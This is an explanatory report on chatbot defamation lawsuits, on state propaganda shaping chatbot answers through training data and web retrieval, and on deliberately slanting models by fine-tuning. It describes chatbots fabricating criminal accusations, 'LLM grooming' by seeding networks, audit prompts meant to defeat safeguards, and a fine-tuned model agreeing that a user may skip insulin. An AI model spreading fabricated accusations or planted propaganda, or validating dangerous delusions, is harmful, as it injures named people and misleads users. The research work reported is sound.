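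Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent because it knew that ChatGPT could make mistakes. In passages quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), the judge answered that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful the developer had been. That would be strict liability, a different standard from negligence. Actual malice was even harder to prove because Walters needed clear and convincing evidence of what OpenAI knew, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

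Disclaimers helped OpenAI because the journalist had seen them. Its terms also told users to check the output for accuracy. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that the ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a gossip who begins by saying "I don't know if this is true or not". The comparison has some force, since a blanket warning does not show which answers are false, and Wolf River's customer left even after hearing that the accusation was untrue. The ruling is best understood as covering one sceptical reader who did not act on what he read.

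The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls Wolf River's case considerably stronger than Walters's, because the company is apparently not a public figure and has evidence of lost business. Wolf River estimates its losses at $110 million to $210 million but has yet to prove them. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. The judge did not decide who was at fault.

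### What a company knows after a complaint

Once someone has complained, a company can no longer say it did not know about the problem. This is central to a lawsuit that Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, filed against Google in Delaware in October 2025. He lists 22 false statements that Google's AI products allegedly made about him between August 14 and October 17, 2025, including that he had sexually assaulted a minor and had a criminal record. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

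On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Under Delaware law, a claim survives at this stage if it could possibly succeed assuming the allegations are true, so she did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone. She also declined to decide whether Google's disclaimers protected it, because she had no evidence of what they said or who had seen them. In *Walters*, the judge had considered disclaimers after both sides had gathered evidence.

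Some of Starbuck's allegations rest on the chatbot's own output. He says it "admitted" that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had built a bias into it. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constant fabrication. Adams let the allegations stand because they might be true, but the chatbot's statements are poor evidence. A chatbot can invent a precise number of users as easily as a criminal record, and nothing yet suggests that this one had access to Google's logs.

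His letters to Google's legal department matter more. He sent them on July 31 and August 12, before any of the 22 statements. Actual malice requires knowledge on the part of particular people responsible for the publication, and letters like these could have given it to them. But the court has not seen the letters, so nobody outside the case knows which statements they identified. A warning about one accusation may also not be enough, because a model that invents an accusation tends to invent a different one next time. To be safe, the company might have to stop the model from writing about that person at all. OpenAI seems to have done something like this in 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers at certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely said went to prison for bribery.

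Starbuck had also sued Meta, whose chatbot falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its AI, according to techyes' *Google robby starbuck defamation lawsuit ai chatbot*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. At that point no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. The 2026 rulings in the two cases against Google awarded none either, deciding only that Starbuck's case may continue and where Wolf River's will be heard.

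### Liability without fault in Europe

Under German law, a court can order a company to stop spreading a falsehood even if nobody proves the company was at fault. In January 2026 two related publishing companies in Munich found that Google's search box completed their shop's name with the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. The overview had mixed up the publishers with other companies, and the first source it cited did not mention them.

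The publishers complained on February 2. Google asked for more information three weeks later, and in the meantime a similar text appeared. On May 28 the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). Earlier German rulings had treated search engines as intermediaries that had to act only after being notified of an obvious violation. The Munich court held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement because it evaluates pages and writes a new answer, which in this case included claims that none of those pages contained.

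Google argued that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement does not normally free its author from liability. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without reading the article. Pew's browsing records support the court, since people hardly ever clicked the sources an overview cited. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

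The ruling grants only a temporary order, with no damages, and the court left open whether Google has to check a statement before anyone complains about it. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google plans to appeal and calls the errors "specific and narrow". Similar mix-ups affect individuals. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac is seeking C$1.5 million from Google in Ontario, alleging that an overview confused him with a sex offender of the same surname and that he lost a concert as a result. techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* notes that no court has yet tested his allegations.

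Individuals in Europe can also use data protection law, which did not cover the Munich publishers because they are companies. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay, even if no one intended to deceive.

In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It wrote that he had murdered two of his sons and received 21 years in prison, but correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian regulator in March 2025, arguing that a disclaimer cannot make false personal data lawful. A task force of European regulators had similarly concluded in May 2024 that warnings help people interpret ChatGPT's output but do not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

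Compliance is difficult because a language model has no entry for Holmen that an engineer could correct. In an earlier case, OpenAI told noyb that it could block information about a person but could not correct a wrong date. Blocking prevents the harm, but it also removes true information that others may have good reason to look for.

### From cases to rates

These cases show that fabricated text can cause harm, but not how often it does. A case enters the record only if someone notices the error, traces it to an AI and has a reason to report it. Wolf River learned why it had lost a contract because the customer told the company. Wolf River would have had no record of a customer who read the same sentence and never called. Settlements such as Meta's also end a case before a court has established what happened.

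The record also leaves out correct answers, because nobody sues when a chatbot finds the right precedent or persuades someone to see a doctor in time. The important measure for the public is how much more or less often people come to harm with a chatbot than they would have without one. Of the evidence here, only the Oxford trial makes such a comparison, and it measured choices about hypothetical illnesses.

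Charlotin does not think there are many court cases "all things considered". That is plausible, given that American federal courts alone receive several hundred thousand new cases a year, but his database gives only a minimum count. To estimate the rate, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings, which the free tools that Hicks describes would make easier. They would also need to check a sample from before 2022, because lawyers made mistakes without AI too.

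To measure harm to health, a study could randomly give people with real symptoms access to a chatbot and follow what happened to them. That would be better than having emergency departments ask patients whether they had followed a chatbot's advice, which would again count only people who came to harm. To measure harm to reputation, testers could ask a model about a random sample of private people many times and count the false accusations, but that wouldn't show how many people read them. If that is recorded anywhere, it is in the companies' logs, and Starbuck's lawyers can now ask the court to make Google hand over its logs.

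## Can propaganda on the open web change what ordinary chatbots say?

A company can train its own chatbot to take a side, and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on slanted text. People without their own model can still try to influence other people's chatbots by publishing text on the web. Developers may collect that text as training data, and it then affects the model's parameters, or a chatbot may find it in a web search while answering a question.

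If the losing party's stories about 40,000 discarded postal ballots were in the training data, a model might repeat them without citing a source for as long as people use it. If the chatbot finds the stories through a search, it will usually link to the party's website, and its answer may improve as soon as a newspaper publishes a correction. A single page is enough to influence an answer based on search if the search engine ranks it highly for the question, but one page among the trillions of words in a training collection will rarely change much.

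### Chinese state media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), examines in six linked studies how propaganda can influence chatbots through their training data. Five concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. The researchers combined 530,694 newspaper articles that followed such scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call this material state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected.

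The researchers first looked for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, a public collection of training data drawn from a large web archive. They counted a document as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third text. About 3.1 million of the roughly 190 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded official websites would still collect most of this text.

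There were 41 times as many documents matching the state text as there were documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because it counts copies of the state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers also counted copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites, the state text still matched 12 times as many documents.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised the state's wording. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases especially typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest. The models produced a near copy for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The state text was therefore very probably in their training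 data. The test does not show how much of it was there, or whether it affected the models' answers about politics.

### Adding propaganda to a model

To measure an effect on answers, Waight and colleagues needed a model whose training they could control, so they used Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three collections: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same period, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. Every version then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the answers from a version without the extra pretraining.

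After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time. The other two collections also made it more favourable to the government, but by less, so any general tendency of Chinese text to be friendlier to China than English text is probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The unscripted news was also under state control and covered similar events, so the scripts themselves seem to have added to the effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is a democracy, while the version trained on the same amount of ordinary web text answered that it is an autocracy.

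The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, and it counts a slightly warmer tone the same as a reversal. The effect also spread to other languages, including English. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean. In that order, the three share fewer and fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

Propaganda might affect a commercial model less. Llama 2's training data had little other Chinese text to offset the propaganda, and the model was trained on the propaganda last, when models tend to retain text best. A large developer mixes such articles with far more material from elsewhere. The experiment shows that state text can cause a slant, and the researchers got a similar result with Llama 3.1, but it can't show how large the slant is in ChatGPT or Claude.

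### The same question in two languages

Models draw more heavily on Chinese training text when they answer in Chinese. If that text slants their answers, commercial models should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about China in both languages and translated the answers. Nine research assistants then compared each pair without knowing which language each answer had come from. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

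The researchers then tested more models, using a language model to judge the answers. Each company's larger model had the larger gap, at 88.2% for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Greater capability evidently did not reduce the gap. Answers in Chinese were often more favorable to Russia and North Korea as well, but not consistently to Britain or the United States.

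Researchers' questions may differ from those people actually ask, so the team repeated the test with 952 real questions about Xi or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In the ChatGPT logs, half of the political requests in Chinese were for text such as school essays and work documents, and 30% were for information or an opinion. Some of the slant may therefore reach people who never used the chatbot but read documents that others wrote with it.

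The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about its government and leaders were in the national language compared with English. Where the press was freest, answers were similar in both languages or slightly less favourable in the national language. The pattern did not appear for questions about the United States or China, so the languages of less free countries do not make models more positive about everything.

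This comparison shows only a correlation, and people in countries without a free press may write favourably about their rulers for many reasons, including fear and patriotism. Censorship could produce the same result by removing criticism, even if the state published nothing. Waight and colleagues concede that each study has other possible explanations and base their case on how well the six fit together. Together, the studies are strong evidence that state control of the media affects chatbots, but weaker evidence of how much of the effect comes from propaganda, because nobody has trained a commercial-scale model without the state's text for comparison. The studies also measured how favourable the answers were, and a favourable answer can be entirely true, so the results don't show how often chatbots give false ones.

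The governments probably didn't intend to influence chatbots, since they were writing for their own citizens. But they now have a reason to try. State media also have an advantage because they are usually free to read and easy for developers to collect, while independent newspapers often charge readers or sue to keep their articles out of training data.

The audits of commercial models dated from November 2023 to early 2025, so Waight and colleagues repeated three of them with models current in 2026 and put the results on a companion website. Every model still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The new models also completed far more of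 the state's phrases than the old ones. Larger models memorise more text of every kind, so this result doesn't by itself mean that propaganda influences them more.

### The Pravda network

Seeding, or "LLM grooming", means publishing text in bulk so that chatbots will learn it or retrieve it. The best-known suspected case is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites unrelated to the old Soviet newspaper. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages and under names such as NATO.News-Pravda.com. The network began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified it in 2024 and traced it to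 TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers, and one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network was probably writing for machines. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

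Dougan's speech is good evidence that some propagandists want to influence chatbots, but it doesn't establish why Pravda exists. A network with few readers may simply be failing. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

Pravda's text could enter training data directly or through other sites. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online influence, reports in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites as sources, and developers commonly train models on Wikipedia. Still, Pravda's effect through training is probably smaller than that of Chinese state media. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same wording,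 and uses a language with little other text and few speakers abroad. Pravda meets the first two conditions, but it spreads its articles over dozens of languages, and its English articles are a tiny fraction of a model's training text.

NewsGuard found direct evidence that chatbots retrieve pages from the Pravda network. It tested ten chatbots in early 2025, and 56 of their 450 answers linked to the network's false stories.

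### A third of answers, or a twentieth

In NewsGuard's test, the chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 34% of their responses, refuted them in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%. NewsGuard chose 15 claims and asked about each in three ways. One prompt was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one was written as if by a propagandist who wanted to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

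Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test in April 2025 and found far less. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, from Manchester and from Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited Pravda didn't endorse its story, but a third of those said reports conflicted, and only one warned that Pravda spreads disinformation.

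One explanation for why chatbots repeat propaganda is data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate the search results. In an example from *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), Russian state media reported in January 2025 that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike on Ukraine. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. Because he did not exist, chatbots had no earlier reporting to find, and several repeated the story. By contrast, when NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which journalists had covered extensively, every chatbot except the Chinese company DeepSeek's correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

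Most of the gap between 34% and 5% probably comes from the choice of questions. In an appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, Alyukov and colleagues list how often each of their 13 questions led to a Pravda citation. The three questions about famous claims, such as whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, produced none. The five questions from NewsGuard's report produced 14 citations, and the five narrow questions that the researchers had matched to particular Pravda stories produced 20.

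Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 citations. It cited Pravda every time on three questions, including one about NATO mercenaries in Odesa, while no chatbot cited Pravda on eight other questions. The 8% average therefore describes hardly any individual question. It also depends on which questions were asked, since the rate was 12.5% for the narrow questions and zero for the famous ones.

The wording of a question also matters. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated as fact the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and got no Pravda citations. The two tests used different chatbots and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger test by the Institute for Strategic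 Dialogue. Chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in almost a quarter of answers to questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views, and in just over a tenth of answers to neutral ones.

The scoring differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim, even if it added a note of caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard did not publish all of its prompts, so outsiders can't rescore its results. It also sells AI companies data for countering false claims, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

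### What later tests add

Three tests from 2026 gave rates from under 10% to about 70%. GDI, a group that studies disinformation, looked for the worst case in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about stories that appeared on Russian state-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. One story said Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI asked Mistral about it eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

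The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models, looking for claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under European Union sanctions. According to *Дослідження* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, about half of the answers refuted the claims, and nearly a third used them without naming their source.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, by the Princeton researchers Greene and Shapiro (2026), reports the largest test. They built a system that generates questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and put 6,000 questions to five leading models.

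| Test | What the questions were about | Answers | Repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDI, 2026 | Russian claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | about 70% |
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False claims on Pravda sites, with some prompts meant to defeat safeguards | 450 | 34% |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims by one Russian organisation | 3,000 | about 17% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine | nearly 90,000 | under 10% |
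| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Famous and obscure Russian claims | 416 | 5% |

The percentages can't be compared directly because GDI counted every answer that repeated a claim, even if the model went on to doubt it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers on contested or false claims. Those rates are still high for current models, probably because there was little reliable text to find.

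Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide to ordinary use, because they asked many more questions and chose them by a fixed procedure. The rate was under 10% for questions drawn from propaganda and lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When models presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. No model was best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. To estimate from these rates how many people are misled, researchers would also need to know how often users ask such questions, which only the companies can see.

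Seeding and data voids can work together, though Alyukov and colleagues treat them as alternatives. They reason that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. But a network that publishes on every subject will also fill the gaps that reliable publishers leave, whether or not anybody planned it, and it can expect to dominate search results only in those gaps. Propagandists can also create a void by inventing a name, as they did with Jepp Hansen. The pattern of citations is better evidence of where seeding works than of whether anyone intended it.

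Russian false claims may reach chatbots even without the Pravda network. In a May 2025 audit, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing the network but still repeated such claims, which they now took from other propaganda sites.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

People who search the web instead of asking a chatbot may find the same propaganda. NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the six chatbots Americans use most, all with web access, and NPR collected results from four search engines.

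The chatbots debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it began by correcting the claim, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot rejected the premise.

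This result is better than the 48% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. Newer models may account for some of the improvement, but the 2026 test also left out the prompts from an imaginary propagandist, which probably raised the score.

NPR counted mixed answers as failures to debunk. Meta AI, for instance, told users that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally after treatment. The magazine had published no such report, and the claim came from a video that impersonated it. Meta AI did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph of its answer, so a reader who stopped earlier would have seen only the false story.

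For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if its answer didn't challenge the false narrative at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the narrative uncritically. This rule favors search engines, since one good link is enough to pass even if nobody opens it, but the chatbots still failed less often. They linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines did, and probably did better because they often assessed the sources they found. ChatGPT, for example, noted that the numbers for a supposed petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media.

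The AI summaries above search results debunked most of the narratives, but less often than chatbots did, and they failed completely more often than the search results. Google's AI Overview was usually right, Microsoft Bing's summaries were usually wrong, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, Bing no longer showed summaries for them. More people see AI summaries than use chatbots for news, even though the summaries did worse than chatbots. Google's, however, did better than the average suggests.

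Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers marked as failures gave useful context and links. The first objection is fair if someone reads the results as a general error rate, but it matters less for comparing chatbots with search engines, since both got the same questions. The test covered only 15 narratives, so small differences between products could be due to chance. All the questions were in English.

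### Answers in Mandarin and Russian

In July 2026, NewsGuard tested the effect of language by asking 11 chatbots about ten pro-China false claims in both English and Mandarin (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*). In response to neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Eight of the 11 did worse in Mandarin, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. ChatGPT had the lowest overall rate, 13%, and DeepSeek the highest, 40%.

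One claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In English, Mistral's chatbot replied that there was no credible evidence of this. In Mandarin, it answered yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. This suggests the difference came from retrieval, because the chatbot found different pages in the two languages.

Training may also contribute. Stock phrases of Chinese propaganda, such as the claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, appeared in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones. Models could have learned these phrases from the repetitive state text that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, though a chatbot could also copy them from a page it had just retrieved.

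The subject mattered at least as much as the language. Chatbots repeated false claims about Taiwan in English 33% of the time, compared with 25% for false claims about the West in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media fill the gap. The audit used only ten claims and lists old versions of products, such as Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, so the size of the difference between languages is uncertain.

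*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a much larger study, found a bigger difference in which sources chatbots cite. Researchers at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Latvian has far fewer speakers than Russian or English, so a small language is not necessarily an easy target. The share of a language's web pages that a hostile state publishes probably matters more than the number of speakers.

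Data voids don't explain this result well, because the Russian sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Most of these sources were openly state-run media and institutions, and the Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations. If a campaign aimed at the election were responsible, one would expect the citations to increase as the vote approached, but they didn't. In a comparison during Sweden's election, 20.9% of answers in Russian cited such sources, which suggests that the assistants' search results in Russian were a large part of the cause.

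Most of the answers were factually sound, so counting citations overstates how much false information voters received. But the assistants rarely mentioned that a source belonged to a state. A bilingual voter in Riga would have seen a source from a hostile state in about one in three answers when asking in Russian, and in one in 25 when asking in Latvian.

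## What happens when a model is trained on biased data on purpose?

Someone who controls a model can train it directly on slanted text. A government or party that only posts such text online cannot be sure that developers will collect it or that chatbots will retrieve it. Waight and colleagues continued Llama 2's pretraining on scripted news, but most people who have tried training a model on slanted text used fine-tuning, which costs less.

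Fine-tuning can change a model's tone, its stance on political questions and the facts it states. Researchers usually measure tone by asking people to rate it, and stance by scoring answers on a political scale. To test stated facts, they check whether the model makes a false claim and repeats it when challenged.

### Demonstrations from 2019 to 2023

In an early test in 2019, extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist manifestos to find out whether a small group could automate its propaganda. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, report that the training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer, which they chose to match the resources of a group without state support. The model continued most prompts with convincingly radical text, but everything it wrote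 sounded like a manifesto, and a version trained on one ideology was hard to adapt to another.

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan, a version of the open-weight model GPT-J. He had trained it on 134.5 million posts from a message board known for racism and conspiracy theories, according to Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*. Kilcher then let bots running the model post on the same board, where they wrote more than 30,000 messages in a few days. The Gradient, an AI magazine, reports that many users were confused at first but concluded the poster was a bot because it posted so often.

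The project took about three months. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, disabled access to GPT-4chan soon after its release, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times and some had put copies elsewhere.

Kilcher also said that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3, because it scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient explains why the higher score was weak evidence that it was more truthful. On the multiple-choice part, all these models did worse than random guessing, so a model could raise its score by forgetting some misconceptions and answering more randomly. On the written part, an irrelevant answer counts as truthful if it contains no false statement.

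RightWingGPT followed in early 2023. Its maker, David Rozado, an associate professor in New Zealand, had given ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them classified its answers as left-leaning. He then fine-tuned a closely related GPT-3 model to lean right. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes him as saying he designed it to favour traditional family values, low taxes and little regulation, among other views. The computing cost $300, according to the Manhattan Institute (2023), the think tank that published his work. The figure excludes Rozado's time and skill, but it shows that money was no longer much of an obstacle.

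These projects used training text that openly expressed the views the model was meant to adopt. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies* (2024) describes a more direct method, in which a model is given a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to the same question and learns to prefer one. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues found that a few slanted examples were enough to change a model's political leaning, and that a slant learned on one topic spread to unrelated ones.

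### Sounding like a partisan

Tone is probably the easiest of the three to change. In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on comments and replies from 16 Reddit communities, including groups for politics, conspiracy theories and fans of podcast hosts. They compared the original and fine-tuned models, each with and without a prompt that named the community and asked for an engaging, natural reply.

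Sixteen people rated replies to ten comments on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which replies a person had written. The fine-tuned model with a prompt scored highest for credibility, at 3.87, against 3.71 for the human replies. Raters found the original model with a prompt the most provocative, at 4.03, so a model did not need partisan training to provoke people.

With so few raters and comments, the difference between 3.87 and 3.71 could easily be chance. "Credibility" meant how human a reply seemed, so the ratings don't show whether anyone would believe its claims. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the model, giving it as 7 billion parameters in one place and 43.54 billion in another. At most, the results suggest that a small model can pass for a Reddit user in a single reply.

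### A slant that spreads

A provider may notice openly partisan training text. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested text that looks harmless. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on at most 200 questions each. One version learned from right-leaning answers about economics and another from left-leaning answers to the same questions. The answers were factually defensible, used dry academic prose and didn't mention parties or politicians. All the training sets passed OpenAI's screening.

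A second model then rated the political lean of each version's answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, from 0 to 1. Graham and colleagues subtracted the rating of the original model's answers from each version's rating. On average, the right-leaning economics moved the model 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning economics moved it 0.168 to the left. Answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing hardly changed.

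The slant even affected choices of physical direction. When asked, for example, which way to turn at a fork in the road or which way to stir a pot, the version trained on right-leaning economics chose right, clockwise or starboard more often than before, and the left-leaning version chose them less often. Neither changed its choices between east and west, so the effect may come from the double meaning of "left" and "right".

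Developers could introduce such a slant by accident. Training on workplace advice that explained employees' problems in structural terms moved the model 0.152 to the left, almost as far as training on the left-leaning economics data did. Even deliberately balanced economics answers moved it somewhat to the right of where it started.

Graham and colleagues also asked leading questions designed to draw out extreme views. The table shows how extreme GPT-4.1 rated the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

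| Training material | Questions probing hard-right views | Questions probing hard-left views |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| False food-safety advice | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The paper describes the model as picking up a hidden political identity from its training examples and applying it everywhere. That explains the left-leaning version fairly well. But training on right-leaning economics raised the score about equally on both sets of questions, so it may also have weakened the model's general restraint. In either case, someone who checked the economics answers before training would have had no warning of the result.

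The effect was much weaker in Google's Gemma 3 12B, which moved only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Judges from other model families gave almost the same ratings as GPT-4.1, so the difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to the choice of judge. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in another.

Training can also change what a model accepts as fact, even when the training text contains nothing false. Graham and colleagues trained one version of a model on accurate food-safety advice written in the tone of a wellness magazine and another on false advice. They measured how firmly each version corrected users who described dangerous delusions, on a scale where 1 is a firm correction. The original model scored 0.74. Training on accurate advice in a wellness tone lowered the score to 0.58, and training on false advice lowered it to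 0.10. When a user described skipping insulin in the belief that blocked chakras cause type 1 diabetes, the version trained on false advice agreed.

### Models with a national label

Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, found that a model adapted for Russians resisted Russian propaganda better than models adapted for Ukrainians. They compared Gemma 3 12B with three fine-tuned versions of it: Lapa and MamayLM, adapted for Ukrainian use, and Saiga, adapted for Russian use.

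The researchers chose ten disputes about the war, such as whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation and whether Ukraine has a Nazi regime. For each one, a model had to divide 100% between the factual position and the Russian narrative. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, using both a formal analytical prompt and a casual one.

Saiga gave the factual position in an average of 78% of its responses to analytical prompts in Russian, compared with 77.5% for MamayLM, 70% for the original Gemma and only 50.5% for Lapa. When the prompts were about the supposed Nazi regime in Ukraine, Saiga gave the factual position 95% of the time and Lapa 30%, although both listed much the same facts, including the poor election results of Ukraine's far right. Saiga's answers labelled the Russian arguments as propaganda, while Lapa's presented them as a legitimate side of a historical debate. Both models'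 answers could have passed a check for invented facts.

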